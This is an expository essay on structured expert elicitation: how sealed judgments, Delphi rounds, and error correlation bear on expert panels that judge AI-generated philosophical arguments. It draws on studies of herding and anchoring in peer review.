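# Structured expert elicitation that keeps judgments independent, and its use on panels judging AI-generated philosophy

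## What independent judgment means on an expert panel

Structured expert elicitation is a family of formal procedures for obtaining and combining experts' judgments. Analysts use it when data are missing or too thin to settle a question. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe panels that estimated how long people with multiple myeloma would survive after a new cell therapy, and how common resistance to particular antibiotics would become. They count an exercise as structured only if the organisers prepare a protocol beforehand and follow it. Protocol designers usually also try to stop panel members from copying one another, because a copied opinion can be mistaken for additional evidence.

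Suppose twelve philosophers read an AI-generated argument and each judges whether it succeeds. Ten say yes and two say no. The split's value as evidence depends on how the ten reached their answer.

If twelve philosophers each judge an argument alone and ten say it succeeds, their vote is good evidence that it does. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out a formula for this situation, which *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List 2004) reassesses. If jurors are independent and equally competent, the support for the majority's view depends on their competence and the absolute margin between the two camps, here ten minus two, but not on the size of the panel. The probability that the majority is right also depends on the starting odds. Suppose each philosopher gets such questions right 60 percent of the time and the starting odds are even. Each yes multiplies the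 odds that the argument succeeds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. The two noes cancel two of the yeses and leave eight, so the odds are 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 to 1, which is a probability of 96 percent. A vote of 54 to 46 among a hundred such philosophers would support the argument equally strongly, because the margin is also eight.

Suppose instead that the first philosopher spoke up and nine others followed without weighing the argument. Then only three of the twelve have judged it, one in favour and two against. The same arithmetic gives odds of 2 to 3 in favour, or 40 percent. On these assumptions, a ten-to-two majority in favour is weak evidence against the argument, and an outsider who sees only the tally cannot know this. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) make the general point in *Independent Opinions?* that where most people blindly follow one opinion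 leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader.

Economists use the term *information cascade* for a kind of following that is sensible for each person who does it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes the simplest case. People choose one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint about the right choice, all hints are equally strong, and each person sees the earlier choices. If the first two people adopt, the third does better to adopt too, even if their own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone later in the line faces the same decision as the third person, so their choices no longer depend on their private hints, and further adoptions add no information.

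Panelists defer when they change a judgment because of who holds another view, or how many people do, and not because of those people's reasons. In the cascade, they defer to the number of people who hold a view. On a panel of philosophers, they are at least as likely to defer to a famous name.

### Two senses of independence

A panel has procedural independence if no member knew another's judgment when recording their own. It has error independence if one expert's mistake does not make another's more likely. An organiser can ensure procedural independence by collecting every answer before releasing any, but no comparable step ensures error independence, because it depends on what the experts had read, learned and assumed before the organiser contacted them.

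Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a related distinction between causal dependence, where one opinion affects another, and probabilistic dependence, where opinions correlate for any reason. They prove that if no opinion affects any other, the opinions are independent once one holds fixed everything that influenced more than one of them. But Condorcet's formula needs judgments that are independent given the truth alone, and isolating the voters guarantees this only if the truth is their only common influence. In their counterexample, sunshine inclines every juror in a courtroom to see the good in the defendant, so jurors who have never spoken to each other still lean the same way on the same day.

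Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that on many expert panels, and arguably in all courtrooms, the facts affect the votes only through a single body of evidence that every member has observed. Twelve philosophers working in separate rooms still read the same text, so they all encounter any persuasive mistake it contains.

Panels of AI judges show the difference between the two senses of independence unusually clearly, because a language model that answers a prompt on its own can't be influenced by the other judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families the same 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of a hundred human annotators as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had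 been independent, the expected number would have been below one.

### How much averaging helps

Aggregation turns individual judgments into one panel judgment, by a formula or by agreement among the members. The simplest formula is the average, which makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy a panel loses when its members share errors.

Suppose each philosopher scores the argument from 0 to 100, and assume for now that a correct score exists. Each philosopher's score is then the correct one plus an error. We also assume that each philosopher's errors average zero over many arguments, that all the errors have the same variance s² (so s is the size of a typical error), and that the correlation between two philosophers' errors, averaged over all pairs, is r.

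The error of the panel's average is the sum of the n individual errors, divided by n. The variance of that sum has two parts. The n separate variances come to ns². Then each of the n experts pairs with n − 1 others, and every such pairing adds a covariance of rs², which comes to n(n − 1)rs² in all. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

variance of the panel's average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

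If r is 0, the variance of the panel's average is s²/n, so averaging twelve experts cuts the variance to a twelfth of a single expert's. If r is 1, the variance is s², and averaging twelve experts doesn't reduce it.

The effective number of experts is the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as precise as this panel's. An average of m independent experts has variance s²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives:

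effective number of experts = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve experts are equivalent to 12/3.2, or 3.75, independent experts when r is 0.2, and to 12/6.5, or 1.85, when r is 0.5. If a single philosopher is typically off by 20 points, the average of twelve is off by about 6 points when r is 0, 10 when r is 0.2 and 15 when r is 0.5.

| Average correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 12 experts | Effective number, 24 experts | Limit for any number of experts (1/r) |
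|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2 |

Doubling the size of a panel adds very little accuracy when the experts' errors are even moderately correlated. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that simulations and experiments suggest five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly robust average, and that adding more than twelve helps little. The choice of experts matters more than their number. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model how correlation between judges arises and cite Robin Hogarth's earlier result that a new expert who lowers the panel's average correlation can improve the panel more than one who is individually more accurate.

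The idea of treating a dependent panel as equivalent to a smaller independent one goes back at least to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The formula needs r, the correlation between experts' *errors*, which is harder to determine on real panels. Broomell and Budescu list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 from sports forecasting. These are high enough to make a second expert seem to add almost nothing, but they measure agreement between experts, who will also agree if they are all tracking the same truth.

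Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, comes closer to that. Cooke took 40 panels of at least ten experts each, with 586 quantities whose true values the organisers knew or later learned, and recorded where the true value fell in each expert's stated probability distribution. The mean correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. Using that for r, twelve experts are equivalent to a little over two independent ones, although a position in a distribution is not quite an error in the formula's sense. Cooke also warns about averaging estimates of open-ended quantities. Some percentage errors were so large that the running average of the errors never settled, and in such cases the variance is unreliable. A score limited to between 0 and 100 at least avoids this problem.

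The effective number measures redundancy among judges, so a redundant panel of good judges can beat a varied panel of worse ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which gives an effective number of about 3.5. They caution that this figure neither predicts how often the majority is right nor means that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. On one set of 400 comparisons in their study, a mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of 3.83, and its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time. Three of the strongest models alone had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time because they were better judges.

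The formula also misses any error that all the panelists share equally. Suppose all twelve philosophers score arguments of a certain type 15 points too high because they share a false premise. Each score is then the correct score, plus 15, plus an individual error. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared 15 points. A correlation measures how errors vary together around their mean, so a constant error does not affect r. The panel could have an effective number of twelve and still score these arguments 15 points too high.

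Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a similar result for votes. They call a problem hard when the evidence misleads, so that each panel member is more likely to be wrong than right. Doctors face a hard problem, for example, if they all rely on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative. In their model, a larger panel is more likely to reach a wrong majority on a hard problem. As the panel grows, the overall probability of a correct majority approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the problem is easy.

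### Why philosophy is a hard case

The discussion so far has assumed that each question has a correct answer, against which the experts' answers could in principle be checked. Hanea and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a structured protocol, which they limit to "hypothetically verifiable" questions, excluding value judgments. The definition covers how much an invasive species will cost a country, but at best it fits awkwardly with whether an argument about personal identity succeeds. Logicians can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers still dispute many of the premises after centuries, and some doubt that every such dispute has a right answer.

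Without a list of which arguments succeed, nobody can measure the calibration of a philosopher's verdicts on them. Calibration is the match between the probabilities an expert gives to claims and how often those claims turn out true. If an expert is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims they give 80 percent turn out true. Without that list, nobody can observe a philosophy panel's errors either, or directly measure how correlated they are. An organiser can still use the formula to work out what would follow if r were 0.2 or 0.5, but not to find out what r is for a particular panel. Agreement is not a substitute for the missing answers, since even on Cooke's panels, where the truth was available, agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

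The other difficulty is that philosophers do much of their work by exchanging reasons and revising their views in response to objections. Suppose that one of the twelve philosophers notices an equivocation in the argument's third step and the other eleven overlook it. If the organiser forbids all contact, that philosopher has one vote or a twelfth of the average, and the decisive objection appears in the results only as an unusually low score. After a short discussion, the other eleven might have changed their minds for a good reason.

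Conversation might also change experts' judgments for bad reasons. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, weigh the benefits and risks of interaction in reviewing journal articles, which is about as close to judging philosophical arguments as the elicitation literature comes. The random errors of independent judges tend to cancel. Interaction, however, makes it more likely that someone identifies an error and the group corrects it, and it can bring out ideas that no member would have had alone. It also brings overconfidence and deference to members who have high status or talk a lot. They propose that reviewers write down their reasoning before sharing and discussing it, and that the judgments themselves stay anonymous. They acknowledge that it is an open empirical question whether this would improve peer review as it has improved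 forecasts elsewhere.

A first-round judgment, which the expert records privately before any feedback or discussion, has procedural independence, and nothing that happens later changes that. A second-round judgment, recorded privately after feedback or discussion, no longer has this independence, but may be better informed because of what the expert learned. An organiser who keeps both can see which experts changed their judgments and ask why, whereas the second-round judgments alone don't show whether an expert was persuaded or deferred to others.

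Four protocols differ mainly in how much contact they allow between experts and how they combine the results. With sealed individual assessments, each expert submits a judgment privately, and the organiser reveals none until all have arrived. In a Delphi study, experts answer in repeated rounds. Between rounds, the organiser gives them controlled feedback, which is a summary of the panel's answers and reasons without names. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss their differences with a facilitator's help, and then make second private estimates, which the organiser combines by a formula. In Cooke's classical model, the organiser tests the experts on seed questions, whose answers are already known or soon will be. The organiser uses the scores to set each expert's performance weight, which is the share that expert's judgment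 gets in the aggregate.

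## Recording each judgment before discussion begins

Sealed individual assessment is the simplest of the four protocols, and the other three begin with some version of it. It takes little more than a form and a deadline, but a careless organiser can still produce an unusable record.

### How to seal a judgment

The organiser starts by fixing the question and the scale. If the question is only whether an argument is good, some philosophers will judge whether the conclusion follows and others whether the premises are true. The numbers on the scale need definitions too. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has reviewers score grant applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), with one adjective for each number. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, note that the NIH leaves reviewers to decide what separates an "exceptional" application from an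 "outstanding" one. The four mock NIH panels they filmed included 71 instances of reviewers explaining their own scores or challenging each other's. A philosophy panel should settle what its numbers mean before anyone scores, or the first-round judgments will not be comparable.

Every expert then receives the same version of the AI-generated text and the same background reading, without seeing anyone else's comments. Each expert enters a judgment, a range and written reasons. A philosopher might score the argument 65, give a range of 50 to 75, and explain that the third step looks weak. Marcoci and colleagues recommend asking for ranges and reasons alongside scores because doing so makes disagreement and uncertainty easier to see. They concede that numbers can look more precise than they are. The IDEA protocol has a four-step question format for eliciting such ranges.

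The organiser timestamps and locks each entry, so any later change creates a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Many review systems skip this step. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, may revise their scores after reading the authors' reply, and the conference's website then displays only the final version. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, could study the revisions because they had archived the original scores when the conference released them.

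Only when every entry is locked does the organiser open the records and let discussion begin.

### Fixing the rules and proving the date

A locked record protects the experts' answers, but the organiser can still influence the result by choosing how to combine them after seeing the scores. Suppose the panel will endorse an argument if its combined score is at least 60. Ten philosophers score it 65, and two who noticed an equivocation score it 5. The argument passes if the organiser uses the median, which is 65, but fails if they use the mean, which is 55.

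Pre-registration removes that choice. Before any judgment comes in, the organiser deposits a dated document that sets out the scoring criteria, the aggregation rule, any pass mark and the treatment of late or incomplete answers. Researchers pre-register experiments in the same way. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), for example, registered the question and design of *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* on the public site AsPredicted. The organiser still has to decide which aggregation rule is right, because the mean and the median treat the two dissenters very differently.

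A public registry can hold the judgments as well as the rules. Someone other than the organiser runs it, dates each file and prevents later edits. But if the registry displays the files immediately, the experts can read each other's answers before discussion begins.

A cryptographic hash avoids this problem. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. The organiser publishes the twelve strings before discussion begins and the twelve files after it ends. Anyone can then run the files through the function and check that the results match the published strings.

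The hash doesn't record when it was made, so the organiser has to post it somewhere they cannot backdate. Short answers can be guessed from their hashes. If a file contains only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, a panel member could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. Adding a long random string to each file, and keeping it secret until the end, prevents this. The organiser should also publish exactly one hash per expert and later reveal the file behind every one. Otherwise someone could submit several contradictory judgments and reveal only the convenient one.

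### What experts do when they see other scores

When the organiser opens the records, the experts will probably disagree a good deal. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript had an average correlation of only 0.34.

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, tested how scientific reviewers respond to such disagreement. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals online. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented this range and placed it above or below the reviewer's own score, at random where the scale left room. The reviewers saw no arguments and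 did not know who the others were, but they changed their scores in 47 percent of reviews. All but one of the changes were toward the invented scores, and most were by a single point. Reviewers in a small control group saw only their own scores again, and they changed none of them in 30 reviews.

The reviewers were deferring, since they had seen only other people's scores. As in an information cascade, deferring can be sensible. Under a standard model of decision-making, almost every reviewer would have changed their own score at least a little if the scores they saw had been real. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy says that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good, but is concerned that some groups revised more than others.

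Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was wider in subfields with few women. The most highly cited reviewers, roughly the top tenth, changed theirs about 24 percentage points less often than others. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for academic rank, stated confidence and how far each review had been from the other reviewers' average. Anonymity did not remove them, perhaps because it hides other people's standing from reviewers but not their own. On a philosophy panel, a famous member who never revises their score could therefore have more than a twelfth of the influence on the second-round average, even if the scores are anonymous.

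The organisers of this competition based their funding decisions only on the initial scores. If they had used the revised scores, four of the six winners would have lost their places because of numbers the researchers invented.

The direction of the other scores may also matter. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, for a total of 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Some of this difference comes from evaluators who scored near the ends of the scale, because there was little room to show them scores in both directions. Among evaluators who started in the middle, the changes were closer in size, 0.63 down and 0.56 up. After adjustment for the evaluators'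 original scores and other characteristics, they were 0.66 and 0.50.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked evaluators to explain their decisions. One evaluator gave a proposal a 5, saw a range of 1–3 and lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a confounding factor. The flaw may well have been real, but the evaluator reported it only after seeing the invented range. Evaluators who saw lower scores were also the most likely to discuss the proposal itself in their explanations (85 percent did, against 74 percent of those who saw higher scores and 62 percent of those who saw similar ones). An organiser therefore cannot assume that a good reason given for a revision is what caused it, but can at least compare it with the reasons the expert wrote before the judgments were revealed.

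### What discussion does to grant panels

Members of a grant panel hear each other's arguments as well as each other's scores. At the NIH, three assigned reviewers score an application before the meeting. The panel then discusses it, and all members without a conflict of interest vote. In *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010) compared the scores before and after discussion for 1,395 applications. The two correlated at 0.78, and the final score fell within the range of the three preliminary scores 80 percent of the time. They judged that discussion made a practical difference to about 13 percent of applications, whose scores changed meaningfully and ended up good enough for possible funding. Not all of that movement came from people changing their minds, because the preliminary score averages three reviewers'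 scores and the final score averages the whole panel's.

Reviewers who changed their minds often left little record of why. According to *NIH peer review*, an analysis of racial disparities in NIH scores, only 43 percent of assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed their scores on individual criteria.

It is harder to find out whether discussion improves the scores. Pier and colleagues recruited 42 experienced reviewers for their four mock panels and had them review applications from the same pool of 25. In every panel, discussion brought the assigned reviewers closer together. In two of the panels, the average gap between the highest and lowest score fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. But the panels moved further apart from one another. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between panels grew from 0.7 points to 1.3.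 That gap should have shrunk if the reviewers had been converging on each application's real merit. With so few applications, the increase is only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

For example, two panels each gave the same application an average preliminary score of 3. In one panel, after discussion, the three assigned reviewers were announcing final scores of 4 when the chair remarked that this was "a very high score", meaning a very good one, given the serious concerns they had raised. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two followed. In the other panel, the reviewers' final average was still 3.

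Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. NIH procedure may add to the pressure to conform, because assigned reviewers announce their scores aloud and the NIH expects other members to say so if they intend to vote outside the range of those scores.

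Panels don't always have much disagreement to resolve. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European grant scheme, experts' independent scores already agreed closely with one another and with the later consensus score.

An organiser might also worry that whoever speaks first will sway the group. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. For half of the borderline papers in the trial, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then invited the least favourable to contribute. For the other half they reversed the order. If the first speaker sways the group, papers in the first half should be accepted more often. Liu and colleagues report that the trial found no evidence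 of this effect. All the reviewers had already submitted their own reviews, which Stelmakh and colleagues thought might make them harder to sway. But the trial had no group that discussed papers without writing reviews first, so it can't show whether the earlier reviews made the difference.

Some funders leave out discussion altogether by using distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals separately. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) describes a comparison of this method with a traditional panel. Many panel members valued their discussion, although it gave dominant personalities more influence.

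### Judging before or after AI advice

Experts can also record a judgment before consulting an AI system. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. The radiologists saw the tool's findings from the start in one arrangement and recorded a provisional reading first in the other. When they recorded a reading first, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they relied on it less without getting better at telling when to rely on it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

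That is a drawback in a clinic, where the aim is a correct diagnosis and the AI is often right. Lower reliance is more desirable on a panel that checks AI-generated arguments, because a philosopher who asks a model for its verdict before scoring is a less independent check on such systems. The study was small, though, and spotting an abnormality on an X-ray is very different from finding a bad premise.

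### Limits of a sealed record

A sealed record shows an outsider what each expert entered and when, but not whether the expert worked alone or read past the first page. Two panel members may have talked on the phone the night before, or one may have pasted the argument into a chatbot and not mentioned it. Written reasons give some protection against careless reading, because a philosopher who has skipped the third step of an argument will struggle to explain without help what is wrong with that step.

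Experts may read more carefully if they expect a discussion. Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, an exploratory study of grant panels, finds that panelists prepare more systematically when they know they will face their colleagues, because their reputations are at stake. An organiser who wants this benefit should announce at the start that the panel will discuss everyone's reasons. Anonymity probably weakens the incentive, because a careless review can't hurt the reputation of a reviewer nobody can identify. Marcoci and colleagues mention the option of revealing reviewers' identities afterwards, which might restore some of the incentive.

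Sealing a judgment may also make the expert reluctant to change it. Someone who has recorded an answer may defend it out of pride, or may adjust too little when new information arrives, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Kargaran and colleagues found that 81 percent of ICLR reviewers' scores in 2024 and 75 percent in 2025 stayed the same after the authors had replied and the reviewers had seen each other's reviews. Disagreement between reviewers fell by only 9 to 10 percent.

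But reviewers may keep their scores because the authors' reply was weak, or because they never engaged with it, rather than out of stubbornness. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that at NeurIPS 2016, another machine learning conference, reviewers took part in the discussion after the authors' reply for only about a third of reviews.

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate anchoring. They asked 108 researchers with computer science publications to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame in which the rating reached only 2.23. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and invited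 them to revise. The frozen graph had lowered their initial scores for the paper's evaluation, so they had reason to raise them. Anchoring would have kept their revised scores below the control group's, but a randomly chosen control score was as likely to be below a revised score as above it.

This is good evidence that recording a score does not always keep people from revising it, though a sample of 108 could miss a small effect. Revising was also easy in this test, because the new evidence was unambiguous and the reviewers could blame the technical fault for their first scores. However, a philosopher who calls an argument sound and then hears about an equivocation in it has to admit to having missed it.

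Organisers can make that admission easier. If the first-round judgments stay anonymous, nobody has to back down in public, unlike reviewers at an NIH meeting, who announce their scores. The organiser can tell the experts from the start that they will make a second private judgment and that the panel will keep both. It also helps to ask every expert for reasons, whether or not they change their score, so that changing a score takes no more explanation than keeping it.

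## Anonymous rounds with controlled feedback: the Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts respond to one another's answers and reasons without talking to each other. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) calls the name somewhat misleading because little about the method is oracular.

### From private answers to a group answer

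Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, follows one question through four rounds: what will the world's population be in 2000? In the first round, each expert privately writes an estimate. The organiser sends everyone the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the experts reconsider their estimates and explain them. Some low estimates rest on the spread of birth control, and some high ones on medical advances that would reduce deaths. The organiser circulates a summary of these reasons without names, and in the third round the experts say which reasons they find unconvincing and why. In the fourth round, the experts see these counter-arguments and give their final estimates, the median of which is the panel's answer.

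A panel judging an AI-generated argument could follow the same steps. If one philosopher pointed out an equivocation in the argument in the second round, the others would read the objection in the third and could respond before anyone gave a final score.

The organiser also needs a rule for when to stop. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) lists three options: stop when the experts agree, when their answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. In that study, the rounds ended once the interquartile range was at most 1 and the standard deviation at most 1.5. Waiting for agreement is risky for a philosophy panel, because the organiser keeps asking until the experts agree and then reports that they agreed. A fixed number of rounds avoids this, and the number can be small, since Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments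 in Group Prediction* that answers converge mainly between the first round and the second.

### Which influences get through

In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) matches each of the method's three main features with a weakness of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members. Studies had found that the person who talks most tends to sway the group but is no more likely to be competent on the problem. Controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. The statistical group answer reduces the pressure to compromise, because the panel can finish with a wide spread of opinions and still have a median.

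Experts can still defer, however. They see from the feedback how far their judgments are from their colleagues', and many of the medical researchers Teplitskiy and colleagues studied changed their scores after seeing only other scores. In a small field, panelists may also recognise who wrote an anonymous argument.

The usual procedure also adds pressure to conform. From the second round on, organisers often ask only the experts whose answers are far from the median to justify them. An expert can avoid writing a justification by moving toward the median, and those already close to it never have to explain their answers. This is another reason to ask every expert to explain their score.

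### The RAND studies

Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran an early Delphi study whose stated aim, quoted in Skulmoski (2007), was to choose the best industrial targets in the United States from a Soviet planner's viewpoint and estimate how many atomic bombs would reduce munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven panelists were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Brown reports that the panelists answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third.

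Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360. (Brown puts the final ratio between highest and lowest at about 3 to 1, slightly wider than these figures imply.) The attack never happened, so nobody learned which estimate was closest. The experts also chose quite different targets, with only the steel industry in common, so their final estimates were for different attacks. Similarly, philosophers could all score an argument 60 but disagree about which step was weak.

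In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues began a series of experiments to test whether Delphi makes answers more accurate. They asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures that could be checked in almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Dalkey reports that after one round of feedback, the median became more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. The improvement was generally small.

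Two of the experiments compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. In the first, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion group's consensus was more accurate on the other 7. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The questionnaire groups were more accurate after their second round than after their fourth, and Dalkey couldn't tell whether they were tired or had run out of useful information.

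In the second experiment, 23 students gave private estimates, saw the median and quartiles, and gave new estimates. The group median improved on 8 questions and got worse on 4. The students then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and estimated again, and the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 8.

Dalkey also cites a study by Robert Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups' forecasts were more accurate on 13 and the comparison groups' on 2, but the comparison groups could use any method they liked, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face. Discussion made seven of the Delphi groups' nine forecasts worse but improved six of the comparison groups' nine. Dalkey acknowledges that these experiments give no simple result. They do suggest that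 discussion has no clear advantage over a median of private answers on questions like these.

Some of the improvement might come simply from having a second chance to think. In an earlier RAND experiment that Brown describes, a control group that reconsidered its answers without any feedback was as accurate as the Delphi group. Dalkey's later results slightly favour feedback. In one comparison, the median for students who received feedback improved on 8 of 20 questions and got worse on 5. Without feedback, it improved on 9 and got worse on 9. Another group without feedback improved on 4 and got worse on 7.

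More surprisingly, seeing each other's reasons did not help the students. In one experiment, students whose answers were outside the middle half wrote down their reasons and the organisers circulated a summary, but this group improved no more than a control group that saw only numbers. The result may not apply to philosophy, because the students could offer each other little more than further guesses about telephones in Africa. Dalkey warned that hard information might have a different effect. A philosopher who points out an equivocation gives the others something they can check in the text.

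### Why convergence is not accuracy

Suppose an argument deserves a score of 40, and five philosophers give it 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The median is 70. After seeing the median, each philosopher moves halfway toward it, and the scores become 55, 65, 70, 75 and 85. The range has fallen from 60 points to 30, so the panel appears much closer to agreement. But the median is still 70, which is 30 points too high, and the one philosopher who was right has moved 15 points away from the correct score.

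The RAND students behaved somewhat like this. Dalkey describes a pull toward the median and a much weaker pull toward the truth. The further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it and the larger the change tended to be. An unexpectedly large number of students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, the edge of the range the organisers had reported. That is hard to explain unless they were responding to the reported numbers.

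Dalkey also found that convergence made agreement less informative. In the first round, students tended to make larger errors on the questions they disagreed about more, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the spread shrank faster than the error, and a given level of agreement went with a larger error than before. He concluded that the students had converged too much. As one remedy, he proposed telling each person only their percentile, so they would know whether their answer was unusual without having a number to move toward.

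Still, the students' medians improved more often than they got worse. This is partly because the students who kept their answers (Dalkey calls them holdouts) tended to be more accurate than those who changed them (swingers). Suppose four philosophers who hold out give an average score of 50, and eight swingers average 80. The panel's average is (4 × 50 + 8 × 80)/12, or 70. If each swinger moves halfway to 70, the swingers' average falls to 75 and the panel's falls to about 67. The panel has moved toward the holdouts, even though each swinger was moving toward the panel's average. This makes the panel more accurate if the correct score is 50, but less accurate if it is 80.

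### Do crowds get worse when they see each other's answers?

Two experiments on crowds reached different results, and the accuracy of the holdouts helps explain why. In the first, *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. Some students saw nothing of the others' answers, some saw the average for their group of twelve, and some saw every answer. Seeing other answers reduced the spread of the students' answers but did not reliably reduce the error of the group's average. It also made the students more confident.

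Joshua Becker and colleagues reported a more favourable result in 2017, in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited more than 1,300 people online to estimate things such as the calories in a pictured meal. Participants worked in groups of 40, and most saw the average guess of the people they were connected to before revising their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate, because people with worse first guesses revised more, just as Dalkey's swingers had. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group's average moved toward that person's guess, and became less accurate if that took it away from the true answer.

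Both teams found that people's answers became more alike, but they disagree about whether the average moves toward the truth. Becker and colleagues say it will if nobody has outsized influence and the people closest to the truth revise least. An ordinary Delphi panel probably meets the first condition, since everyone sees the same median and every answer counts equally toward it. The second is more doubtful for philosophers. Some will refuse to move because they understand the argument better, and others because they have spent years defending their view in print. Without an answer key, the organiser can't tell which of these groups is pulling the average.

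### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman (1974), who worked at RAND, attacked the method in *Delphi Assessment*. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He objected that organisers asked vague questions, accepted snap judgments on complex issues and had no repeatable way of choosing experts, whose answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He described the resulting agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

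Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally, though he allowed that it might be useful for exploring a problem informally. He acknowledged that he had not surveyed all the applications or proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

In a 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple statistical combination of individual judgments, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

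These counts make it hard to argue that Delphi is worthless for factual estimates, though they don't show how large the advantage was. Rowe and Wright also argued that many of the experiments had tested a poor version of the method, using students instead of experts and giving only numerical feedback. A Delphi study with real experts who exchange reasons might do better, although Dalkey's experiment with reasons doesn't support this.

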